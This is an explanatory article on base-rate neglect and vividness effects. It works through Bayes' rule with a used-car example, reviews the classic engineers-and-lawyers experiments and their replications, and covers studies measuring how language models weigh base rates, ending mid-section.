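# Do Language Models Give Striking Details More Weight Than Base Rates?

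## What it means to give a detail too much weight

Base-rate neglect is the error of giving too little weight to how common something is in general when judging its probability from information about a particular case. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly with short written problems that pair a description of a person with a statistic about the group they come from. In 1980, the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross made the related argument that vivid, concrete information sways people more than dry, abstract information, even when the dry information is better evidence.

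Researchers now give similar problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Judging whether a person or a program gives a detail too much weight requires a standard for how much weight is right, and probability theory provides one.

### Bayes' rule

The base rate is how common something is in the relevant group. Suppose 5 in 100 used cars of a certain model have a gearbox fault. A buyer test-drives one and hears a grinding noise. The noise is an individuating detail, meaning information about this particular car.

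How far the noise should change the buyer's mind depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more often the detail occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Say that the noise is four times as common in faulty cars as in sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers, and it is easiest to use with odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false):

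posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives prior odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 / (4 + 19), or about 17%. So the car is probably fine despite the noise.

If that seems too low, it helps to count cars. Suppose that 80% of faulty cars grind and 20% of cars without the fault do. Out of 1,000 cars, 50 are faulty, of which 40 grind, and 950 are not, of which 190 grind. The buyer's car is one of the 230 that grind, and only 40 of those have the fault. The buyer wants the chance of a fault given the noise, which is easy to confuse with the 80% chance of the noise given a fault. Doctors sometimes make the same mistake with medical tests, as Shavit (2026) notes in *Two base rates, two weights*.

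### Underweighting the base rate, overweighting the detail

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and each term can then have a weight of its own:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The economist David Grether introduced this form in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule, which is the special case where a and b both equal 1. A reasoner underweights the base rate if a is below 1 and overweights the detail if b is above 1. These are different errors, and they lead to different answers once the problem changes, as the table shows for the gearbox.

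| Reasoner | 5% of cars faulty, grinding noise | 50% of cars faulty, grinding noise | 5% of cars faulty, detail with likelihood ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (a = 1, b = 1) | 17% | 80% | 5% |
| Underweights the base rate (a = 0.5, b = 1) | 48% | 80% | 19% |
| Overweights the detail (a = 1, b = 2) | 46% | 94% | 5% |
| Underweights both (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 31% | 67% | 19% |

On the original problem, someone who underweights the base rate answers 48% and someone who overweights the noise answers 46%, which is too close for an experimenter to tell the two errors apart. If the base rate is 50%, the prior odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so a has no effect and any error must come from b. If the detail is worthless, b has no effect instead.

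The bottom row also explains why some older experiments found conservatism, in which people revise their opinions too little in the light of evidence, while others found base-rate neglect. A person who underweights both the base rate and the evidence can show either pattern, depending on the numbers in the problem. This is possible even though Shavit describes the two as opposite in behaviour, with too little movement away from the base rate in conservatism and too little toward it in neglect.

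An experimenter can estimate the base-rate weight, a, without knowing the likelihood ratio, by changing the base rate and leaving the detail alone. The weight is the resulting shift in log odds divided by the shift that Bayes' rule requires. A value of 1 is correct, and 0 means the base rate was ignored completely. Suppose a buyer who hears the noise puts the chance of a fault at 40% when 5 in 100 cars are faulty, and at 50% when 20 in 100 are. The 50% is exactly right, but the odds rose only 1.5-fold between the two cases when they should have risen 4.75-fold, so the base-rate weight is about 0.26. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning. The method suits problems built on personality sketches, because nobody knows their true likelihood ratios. The best-known experiment in the field, about engineers and lawyers, relies on the same logic.

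An average can hide how individuals answered. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave online participants the same problem in two wordings. In one, a computer picks urn A with probability 25% or urn B with probability 75% and draws a green ball from it; 80% of the balls in A are green, and 20% of those in B. In the other, 25% of a city's taxis are green, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports that the taxi in a hit-and-run was green. The likelihood ratio is 4 in both, and the probability that the ball came from A, or that the taxi was green, is 57%. The urn answers averaged 52%, but hardly anyone answered 52%; most answers clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. In the taxi version, many more people answered about 80%.

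In the weighted formula, an answer of 25% means that b is zero, and an answer of 80% means that a is zero. Many participants seem to have used one number and ignored the other, and the witness story changed which number they used. Bordalo and colleagues explain this by proposing that people pay attention to the features of a problem that stand out to them and use only the statistics attached to those features. If that is right, a and b are useful for describing a set of answers but shouldn't be read as fixed traits of the person who gave them.

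### Vivid, salient, relevant

A detail can be vivid, salient or relevant, and these are separate properties. *Who Believes the Hype?* (Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman, 2011) quotes Nisbett and Ross's 1980 definition, by which information is vivid to the extent that it is "emotionally interesting", "concrete and imagery-provoking" and close to the reader "in a sensory, temporal, or spatial way". This makes vividness a property of the information itself. Business news often uses vivid wording, such as saying that a company blew away analysts' forecasts instead of exceeding them, or that its growth was explosive instead of strong. When Hales and colleagues tested such wordings on people playing investors, they kept the company's financial figures the same. This matters because without figures, a reader might reasonably take "explosive" to mean faster growth than "strong".

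Salience depends on the surroundings. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) call a stimulus salient when it draws attention automatically because it contrasts with its surroundings, is surprising, or is prominent. They give the example of a red jacket among black tuxedos. A black tuxedo in a room full of red jackets would be just as salient. By the same reasoning, a dull sentence can be salient if it is the only one in capital letters. They add that following salience is often useful, as when people notice a barking dog, and that it leads people astray only when what stands out differs from what matters for the decision.

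The likelihood ratio measures how relevant a detail is to a hypothesis. A detail with a ratio of 1 is irrelevant, however striking it seems, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more diagnostic the detail is.

*Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* reports an experiment in which Smith and Shaffer wrote three versions of a health message, varying its vividness but not its argument. The plain version said that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another described reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". Readers rated the two about equally vivid, at 8.07 and 7.93 on a nine-point scale. But only the accident imagery was relevant to the dangers of drinking, and only the message that used it helped readers recall the arguments.

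A striking detail can still be strong evidence. Suppose a mechanic drains the oil from the buyer's gearbox and finds it glittering with metal fragments, which are 200 times as common in faulty cars. The odds of a fault rise from 1:19 to 200:19, a probability of about 91%, so someone who ignored the base rate would not be far off. Now suppose the seller instead tells a vivid, moving story about driving a newborn daughter home in the car. Its likelihood ratio is presumably close to 1, so the probability should stay at about 5%. A dull detail, such as a part number on an invoice, might settle the matter by identifying a defective batch of gearboxes.

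Strictly speaking, a vividness effect is a change in judgement that vivid wording causes when the information is the same, so showing that a striking detail changed someone's answer is not enough to establish one. Many experiments do not isolate the effect. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) lists the ways researchers have made messages vivid, including adding pictures, using concrete words and replacing statistics with a narrative. Replacing a statistic with a narrative changes what the reader is told as well as how colourful the message is.

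### Resemblance and ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman proposed two mental shortcuts that could lead people to misjudge probabilities, and they predict errors in different places.

Representativeness is judging how probable a category is by how closely the case resembles its typical member. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, illustrate it with Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as shy, tidy, helpful and fond of detail. Steve sounds more like a librarian than a farmer. There are many more farmers than librarians, but that doesn't change how closely Steve resembles either, so a person who judges by resemblance alone will ignore this difference. In the weighted formula, *a* falls toward zero. This can happen whenever the description fits the stereotype, even if it isn't vivid and doesn't stand out.

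Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people judged first place more common for most of them, apparently because words that begin with K are easier to think of than words like "ask". The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall. But a vivid example could make something seem more common than it is, because it comes to mind more easily than its frequency warrants.

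Availability therefore distorts a person's estimate of the base rate before they combine it with other evidence. A buyer whose brother's gearbox failed spectacularly on a motorway might put the share of faulty cars at 15% instead of 5%. After hearing the noise, this buyer could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still arrive at a 41% chance that the car is faulty, which is too high. If the seller states the true base rate, that error should shrink or vanish, but someone who judges by resemblance may ignore the figure. Most of the classic problems state the base rate, so they test representativeness better than availability.

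### What a language model might do

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. This training produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. Developers usually then train the model to follow requests and give answers that people approve of, which produces an instruction-tuned model. One common method uses data on which of several responses human raters prefer.

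Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. This often improves results, though researchers disagree about how well the written steps reflect the process that produces the answer. Reasoning first could matter a great deal for base rates, because multiplying 1/19 by 4 is easy for a model that has written down Bayes' rule. A model that reasons first may therefore avoid an error made by one that answers at once. Outside textbook problems, however, prompts rarely supply a likelihood ratio, so the model has to judge how much a detail reveals.

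Tests of such models could have three broad outcomes. First, models might share the human error, which wouldn't be very surprising because they learn from human writing and human raters often help to shape their answers. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring biases in models, cites 2024 work by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who found that GPT-4, now several generations old, neglected base rates about as often as people do.

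Models might instead reason close to Bayes' rule. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They asked each model which was which, before and after revealing that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also asked how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, and applied Bayes' rule to each model's own estimates. Both models' final answers came close to what the rule gives, as people's had in an earlier study. But in at least 99% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the base rate can't affect the answer. Treating surgery as conclusive is nearly right, but it means the result reveals very little about how these models weigh a base rate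 against an ordinary, inconclusive detail.

Other evidence suggests that models respond too little to details. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule, but that every model in the study updated less than the evidence required. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models' beliefs correlate moderately with the Bayesian answers, and differ from them even when the prompt tells the model to follow Bayes' rule. These models could also imitate a reasoner with particular values of a and b when asked, so the measured weights may depend heavily on the instructions.

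The remaining possibility is that models are distracted by different details than people are. Vitali and Banaji mention a failure that Gonen and colleagues named semantic leakage in 2025. Given that someone likes the colour yellow, a model may predict that this person drives a school bus, even though "yellow" is an ordinary word with no emotional charge or story attached. A model could have a base-rate weight near 1 on every classic problem and still have this weakness, and an experimenter who tried only the details that sway people would miss it.

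## The engineers and lawyers problem, given to people and to models

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 people read the same story with the numbers swapped: 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read five descriptions, supposedly a random selection from the 100, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. (Half of them judged the chance that he was a lawyer instead, which made no difference.)

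One of the men was Jack, a 45-year-old married father of four. He was conservative, careful and ambitious, took no interest in politics, and spent his free time on home carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Jack sounds like an engineer, but we don't know how much more likely an engineer is than a lawyer to fit his description.

Comparing two base rates gets round this, as it did with the gearbox. If R is Jack's likelihood ratio, the odds that he is an engineer should be:

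- told of 70 engineers: 70/30 × R
- told of 30 engineers: 30/70 × R

Dividing the first by the second cancels R and leaves 49/9, or about 5.44. The odds should be 5.44 times as high in the group told of 70 engineers, for Jack's description and any other, as long as both groups treat the description as equally strong evidence. If people told of 30 engineers put the chance that Jack is an engineer at 60%, people told of 70 should put it at 89%.

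The actual answers, averaged over the five descriptions, were 50% in the group told of 30 engineers and 55% in the group told of 70. The odds were only 1.22 times as high in the second group, which corresponds to a base-rate weight of about 0.12. The difference was small but statistically significant, so even here people did not ignore the base rate completely.

When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man chosen at random, without describing him, the two groups typically answered 30% and 70%, correctly matching the base rates they had been given. Kahneman and Tversky also described Dick, who was 30 years old, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. They wrote this description to reveal nothing about his profession, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the answers should again have been 30% and 70%. The median was instead 50% in both groups, so an uninformative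 description was enough to make people drop a base rate they had used correctly without one.

A companion study suggests that they were judging by resemblance instead. It concerned Tom W., a graduate student described as clever, orderly and fond of corny puns, with little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities and education, though a third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students relied on the description even though it supposedly came from projective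 tests, in which people interpret ambiguous images, and they expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

### A rerun with 2,058 people

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave the problem to 2,058 Americans as part of a much longer survey. Each person saw one version and judged only Jack. People told there were 30 engineers gave a mean answer of 52.17%, and those told there were 70 gave a mean of 68.01%.

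As odds, these are 1.09 and 2.13, so the odds nearly doubled. The base-rate weight is therefore:

log(2.13 / 1.09) / log(5.44) ≈ 0.39

About four weeks later the same people answered the same version again. The means were 52.39% and 70.71%, and the weight was about 0.46.

People underweighted the base rate in both experiments, but by less in 2025. Toubia and colleagues count the 2025 result as a failure to replicate, because they took the 1973 finding to be that the base rate makes no difference. But the two groups in 1973 also differed significantly, so the original result would fail by that standard too. Some of the difference between the two results may come from the materials, because the 1973 averages cover five descriptions, including Dick's, and the rerun used only Jack's.

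The weight of 0.39 comes from two group averages, so it may not describe any individual participant. Suppose 40% of the participants applied Bayes' rule correctly with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for Jack's description, while the other 60% answered 60% whatever the base rate. The averages would be 52% and 67%, very close to the real ones. The clustered answers to the urn and taxi problems, described earlier, make a mixture like this plausible.

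### Whether people had reason to set the base rate aside

In 1975 Nisbett and colleagues attributed base-rate neglect to the vividness of personal descriptions. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, doubted this, because people make the same mistake on problems that contain nothing vivid. One such problem gave only two statistics: suicide is three times as common among single people aged 25 to 35 as among married people, and 80% of the age group is married. Thirty-seven people estimated how many of 100 suicides in this group were single. The correct answer is 43, but their median answer was 75, which ignores the 80% figure and would be right if half the age group were single.

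Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and judge by the most relevant piece, combining two pieces only if they seem equally relevant. This fits the answers about Dick and the man with no description, because the base rate would seem most relevant until people get a fact about the individual, even a useless one. It also fits a study by Lyon and Slovic, who gave people a taxi problem along with arguments for using the base rate, the witness or both. Half chose the argument for using the witness alone.

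This account may be circular, since the main sign that people find a number irrelevant is that they ignore it. But it does make a testable prediction, which is that people will use a base rate when they can see it as a cause of the outcome. For example, a buyer might take a 5% fault rate more seriously on hearing that the manufacturer had fitted a weak bearing. Bar-Hillel tested the prediction with other problems and confirmed it. Neglecting the base rate in the engineers problem is still a mistake, because Bayes' rule applies whether or not the base rate seems relevant.

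That is true only if the descriptions were drawn at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) pointed out in *Presentation and Content* that earlier researchers had told participants they were, but had written them to fit a stereotype or to fit neither profession. Anyone who suspected this had good reason to disregard the 30/70 split. Outside the laboratory, too, people rarely meet a random member of a known population. For example, a man at a dean's birthday party is not a random draw from the country's workforce, so national figures on occupations are a poor guide to his job.

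Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore let some participants watch the draw. They tested 97 students at the University of Constance, about half of whom read the usual story. The experimenter showed each of the others ten sheets of paper, three marked E for engineer and seven marked L for lawyer, or the reverse. The experimenter then folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one and read the description on the back. (Unknown to the students, every sheet in an urn carried the same description, which ensured that everyone judged the same six men.)

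Among students who only read about the draw, answers were on average 9.8 percentage points higher when most of the men were engineers. Among those who watched it, the difference was 17.3 points. Bayes' rule, applied to each student's own answers, required a difference of about 28 points. Watching the draw had an especially large effect on answers about Dick. Students who read the story gave him a 60% chance of being an engineer in one version and 61% in the other, while students who watched the draw gave 56% and 73%.

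Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that people use base rates when they picture the problem as a random draw. Their second experiment used a problem about football, which they expected people to picture that way from everyday experience. The answers were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule. But the students in the urn experiment may have used the base rate because they saw it in concrete form, as seven sheets marked L going into the urn. Nisbett and Ross would expect concrete information to count for more. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the students who watched the draw also saw the base rate on paper.

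The table puts the human results on one scale.

| Experiment | 30% engineers | 70% engineers | Base-rate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, five descriptions | 50% | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, read about the draw, six descriptions | 46.8% | 56.6% | 0.23 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, watched the draw, six descriptions | 43.9% | 61.2% | 0.41 |
| Toubia and colleagues, Jack only, first time | 52.2% | 68.0% | 0.39 |
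| Toubia and colleagues, Jack only, second time | 52.4% | 70.7% | 0.46 |

For Jack alone, the students who read about the draw answered 71% and 81%, which gives a weight of 0.33. This is fairly close to the rerun's 0.39, which supports the idea that the choice of descriptions explains part of the difference from 1973.

All these weights are probably somewhat low because they are calculated from group averages. Someone who answers 95% when told of 70 engineers should answer 78% when told of 30, a drop of 17 points, while someone who starts at 50% should drop by 34 points. Using the group mean treats everyone as if they had answered near the middle, where the required change is largest. For the students who only read about the draw, this method requires a difference of 37 points instead of 28.

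In a 1996 review, Jonathan Koehler argued that psychologists had overstated base-rate neglect, and the replications he tabulated support this. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, combined those replications with the 1973 results. They found that, for descriptions that fit a stereotype, the odds differed about twofold between the two versions, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.41 on the base rate. The 1973 experiment, the most famous of the series, therefore seems to be one of the most extreme.

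Koehler's review drew many replies. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) argued that Koehler had paid too little attention to the difference between requiring people to adopt a base rate as their own probability and permitting them to. This difference matters a good deal for the man at the dean's party, who belongs to many groups with different base rates, but less for Jack. If someone really did pick Jack's description at random from a set of 100, it is hard to see what starting point other than the base rate in that set would be reasonable.

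### Both versions in one prompt

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the Jack problem and fifteen other classic questions about judgement and choice to twelve language models released between 2022 and 2024. They tested a leading model, a smaller version of it and an older model from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. All twelve models are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest.

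The researchers ran each question 100 times on each model. A single prompt contained both versions of the Jack problem, first with 70 engineers and then with 30, and an instruction to treat the two as completely separate. The model had to give a probability for each version, followed by its confidence, an explanation of under 50 words, and a label for its reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The required format put the probability first, so the model could not write out a chain of thought before answering.

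Bini and colleagues classed an answer as rational if someone with rational beliefs would give it, as human-like if it was irrational in the way that most people's answers are, and as "other" if it was neither. On the Jack problem, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational answers in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus gave a human-like answer in 10 runs and an "other" answer in the remaining 90.

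These results don't show that three of the models weigh base rates better than people do, because nobody in the human experiments saw both versions. A reader who sees Jack twice, with only the numbers changed, can easily guess that the numbers are supposed to matter, so people might also do much better on the problem in this form. The labels also don't show the size of the effect. Since Jack's likelihood ratio is unknown, many pairs of answers are consistent with Bayes' rule, and many others move in the right direction but not far enough. A base-rate weight would distinguish a model whose answers move a third of the way from one whose answers don't move at all, but it can't be calculated from the three labels.

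Ten of the sixteen questions tested beliefs, including sample size, the gambler's fallacy and anchoring as well as base rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers on all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Across all four model families, the leading models were about 24 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than their smaller versions, and about 41 points more likely than the older models. On questions about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, the larger models were instead less rational. Visually striking price movements also influenced them more when they invested on the basis of stock charts.

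Bini and colleagues suggest that more training data and computing power help larger models identify statistical truths. This is a guess, and it leaves open whether the models learned to weigh base rates or learned what to say about well-known puzzles.

### A new problem on the same plan

Li and Rui tested several of the same models in July 2024, with very different results. They wrote a new problem about Jason, a professor whose description came from a set of 100. In one version, 75 professors taught computer science and 25 taught humanities. In the other, the numbers were reversed. The odds that Jason was a computer scientist should therefore have differed ninefold between the two versions. One description of Jason fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist, another that of a humanities scholar, and a third fitted neither. Because models can answer the same question differently each time,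 Li and Rui repeated every question and averaged the answers.

The next table shows their results as base-rate weights. The last row gives their average for people on the engineers problem, which uses two stereotypes, an engineer and a lawyer.

| | Fits neither stereotype | Fits a computer scientist | Fits a humanities scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
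| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People (engineers problem) | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

When the description was uninformative, most of the models correctly answered 75% and 25%. People do much worse, as the answers about Dick showed. But when the description fitted a stereotype, almost every model gave the base rate less weight than people do. GPT-4, which Bini and colleagues had classed as rational in every run, came close to ignoring the base rate.

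GPT-4o put the chance that the stereotypical Jason was a computer scientist at 78% when 75 of the professors were computer scientists, and at 74% when 25 were. For both answers to be right, the description would need a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in the first case and about 8.5 in the second. Both versions used the same description, so at least one answer must be wrong.

The models could also avoid the error. When Li and Rui changed one word in the prompt, asking GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the answers became 95% and 67%. Both imply a likelihood ratio of about 6, and the base-rate weight rose from 0.10 to 1.05. The new wording led the model to work through Bayes' rule step by step. On a separate set of problems that supplied every number needed, the five strongest models in the study averaged above 90% accuracy on 13 of 16 questions without such a hint.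 People had done far worse on most of those 13.

Li and Rui conclude that the models have two ways of judging probability, one based on Bayes' rule and one based on similarity, and that the form of the question determines which they use. The results fit this well, because a model with a fixed tendency to underweight base rates would not get the uninformative description exactly right, and its answers shouldn't depend on the word "compute". But a model can get the uninformative description right by repeating the 75% in the prompt, so those correct answers don't prove that it applied Bayes' rule.

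Li and Rui suspect that the similarity-based judgements come from the training that turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Developers often train a reward model, which scores answers, on pairs in which a human rater preferred one answer to the other. Because each pair has one good and one bad example, the reward model learns which features separate them but not how common either kind is. The study tested only instruction-tuned models, so this is a conjecture. A natural first test would be to give the Jason problem to the corresponding base models.

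### Base rates that the prompt leaves out

The problems so far state the base rate, but most real questions do not. Li and Rui's last experiment was closer to those questions, and to the study of Tom W. They described a graduate student called Adam and asked how likely he was to be in each of three fields: agricultural and veterinary science, business administration, and computer science. The description fit a student in the first field, which is by far the smallest. The prompt gave no figures for the size of the fields, so the models had to supply their own.

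All five models' probabilities for each field closely followed their ratings of how similar Adam was to a student in that field, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.94. The probabilities correlated negatively with the models' own estimates of how common the fields are, at between −0.84 and −0.90. These figures are weaker evidence of base-rate neglect than they seem, because they partly reflect the design. With three fields and a description that fits the smallest, any reasoner who takes the description seriously could produce a negative correlation.

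The better evidence is that the models' answers were inconsistent with their own estimates. In one form of the question, GPT-4o estimated that 3% of graduate students were in the agricultural and veterinary field, but gave Adam a 66% chance of being in it. That increase would be justified only if his description were about 60 times as common among students in the field as among others. Asked directly, GPT-4o gave figures that made it only 1.02 times as common. Li and Rui take this to mean that the description was uninformative and the 66% far too high. The 1.02 may also have been wrong, since it would be strange for a description written to resemble veterinary students to fit everyone else just as well. Either way, the 66% did not follow from GPT-4o's other figures.

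Telling GPT-4o to use Bayes' rule did not solve the problem. Li and Rui tried four prompts, each insisting on the rule more strongly than the last. With the first three, GPT-4o mentioned the rule but still judged by resemblance. With the fourth, it did the calculation but started from the wrong base rate. It used figures between 10% and 30%, although it had answered between 2% and 4% when asked separately about the field's size.

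A model that starts from such a figure can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be badly wrong, like the buyer who overestimates how many gearboxes fail. The description of someone who sounds like a vet may have raised the estimate of how common vets are, though Li and Rui did not test this. They recommend putting base rates in the prompt when they are known, but the Jason problem shows that this is not always enough.

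### A puzzle that models have probably read

The engineers and lawyers problem has been famous for fifty years, so the training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet very likely contains many copies of the problem and its solution. Success on it is hard to interpret because a model that weighs base rates well will pass, but so may a model that has only learned that the base rate matters in this particular puzzle.

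Suppose 95% of models that weigh base rates properly would pass the test, and 80% of the others would also pass because they remember the solution. Passing would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which makes it weak evidence of good reasoning.

A model's wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may be reproducing the wrong answers that people gave, which often appear next to the question in accounts of the problem. The risk is greater if the prompt asks the model to answer as a person would. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini imitate each of their participants, using that person's other survey answers. On the Jack problem, the imitations, like the people, gave different answers in the two versions. On another classic test, of whether an irrelevant number sways people's estimates, 98.8% of the imitations gave the exact number of African countries in the United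 Nations, and the bias vanished. This doesn't show that the model resists the bias, because it could recall the number and didn't need to estimate it.

Li and Rui made the problem harder to recognise by writing new descriptions and changing the professions and the numbers. Their story of psychologists and 100 descriptions still follows the original closely enough that a model could recognise it, yet the models did badly. The good results in Bini and colleagues' study may have come from memory, but that study also showed both versions at once and scored the answers differently, and either of these could explain the gap. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give the same models the old and the new wording, one version per prompt, and report the probabilities themselves.

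## One vivid story against a survey

A careful buyer wants a solid Swedish car. The experts at *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products and surveys its readers, prefer the Volvo to the Saab, and several hundred owners report that the Volvo needs fewer repairs. The buyer decides on a Volvo and mentions this at a party. An acquaintance is horrified. He says his brother-in-law had a Volvo whose fuel injection failed, then its rear end, then its transmission and clutch, and the brother-in-law sold it for junk after three years.

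Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues invented this buyer for *Popular induction*, a chapter first published in 1976. They pointed out that the story adds one car to a sample of several hundred. If 400 owners averaged one major repair in three years and the brother-in-law's car needed four, including his car would raise the average to about 1.01. Nisbett and colleagues thought that anyone who claimed to be swayed so little by the story was being dishonest or had very little self-knowledge.

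A buyer who couldn't afford a new transmission might reasonably care how much the worst Volvos cost their owners, which an average repair record doesn't show. But the worst Saabs presumably cost a lot too, and the buyer heard no story about one at the party.

### From the group to the person, and back

The example followed an experiment that Nisbett and Borgida published in 1975. They told students about a study in which each participant heard someone in a nearby room having what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. Some students also learned that most participants had never helped, or had helped only after a long delay. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) report in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that knowing this did not change students' predictions about whether a particular participant would help quickly. These students were also just as likely to blame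 one man's failure to help on his personality as students who hadn't been told.

In a reversed version of the experiment, Nisbett and Borgida told other students nothing about the group, but introduced two of its members and revealed that neither had helped. These students concluded that most of the group had probably behaved the same way. They readily generalised from two people, whereas the earlier students had made little use of the group statistic when judging individuals. Nisbett and Borgida suggested that the statistic had so little effect because it was remote and colourless. They thought that their experiments had "bleak implications for human rationality", a phrase that Kornblith (1993), in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground*, quotes as typical of the period.

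The result does not always hold. In 1977 Gary Wells and John Harvey found that students did use information about the group when the experimenters told them the group was a random sample. People also use base rates easily in some everyday settings. Nisbett and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody thinks a student is brilliant for getting an A+ on an exam in which no one scored below A−.

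Borgida and Nisbett's 1977 experiment came closer to the car buyer's choice. University of Michigan students who planned to major in psychology chose courses to take later. One group read the average ratings, on a five-point scale, that students had given each course after taking it the previous term. Another group met a few older students who rated the courses on the same scale and commented briefly on each. A control group got no information. The older students' comments substantially affected which courses people chose, while the averages had little effect.

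Like the engineers and lawyers problem, this experiment tests whether people use a statistic about a group. But it can't provide a base-rate weight, because the students were choosing courses, not estimating probabilities, and no choice was correct for everyone. The comments also gave reasons, which an average rating doesn't. A student who doesn't mind heavy reading learns more from hearing that a course has a lot of reading but is well organised than from an average of 4.2.

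### The welfare recipient and the prison guard

Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett (1980) studied how people reason in the other direction, from a single case to the group. They had people read an unflattering article about a woman who had been on welfare for many years. They told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare and others that she was not. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told a third group nothing about how typical she was. The story made attitudes to welfare less favourable, and Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary of the results, reports that this happened whether readers thought she was typical or not.

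In a companion experiment, people watched a videotaped interview with a man they believed to be a prison guard. In one version he was humane, and in the other he was contemptuous of the prisoners. People who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than those who saw the contemptuous one. Again, it made little difference whether the experimenters had described the guard as typical or atypical.

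How the guard was chosen should have made a large difference, because the likelihood ratio depends on it. Suppose a viewer thinks that either 60% or 20% of guards are brutal, and that the two are equally likely. If the interviewer picked a guard at random and got a brutal one, the viewer should raise the probability of the 60% hypothesis from 50% to 75%, because that result is three times as likely under it. But if the interviewer searched through 60 guards for the most brutal, the search would almost certainly find a brutal one under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the viewer should stay at 50%.

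An atypical case can still be informative. A reader who had never imagined that someone could spend so long on welfare learns that it happens. That might justify some change of opinion, but a smaller one than a typical case would.

Both experiments test generalisation from one case, so a model could do badly on them and still have a base-rate weight of 1, or do well and neglect base rates.

Researchers disagree about how widespread this insensitivity is. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* proposes that it is general. On this account, people judge from whatever sample they have, which tends to contain nearby or salient things, and they cannot correct for how the sample arose. Lawson (2009) found that people sometimes do take into account how a sample arose. They generalised differently when someone picked out robins and discovered plaxium (an imaginary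 property) in their blood than when someone picked out animals with plaxium and discovered that they were robins. The first sample is evidence about robins, while the second is evidence about animals with plaxium.

This may be because it was easier to see how the sample was chosen in the robin problem, whereas a man talking about his work in a prison doesn't look like a sample. Nisbett and colleagues argue that people reason statistically when they can see what is being sampled and how. For instance, they expect most employers to prefer a 20-minute interview to a 5-minute one because a short interview gives a less accurate picture of the candidate.

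### What else differs between a story and a statistic

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect, as psychologists had studied it until then, was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola).

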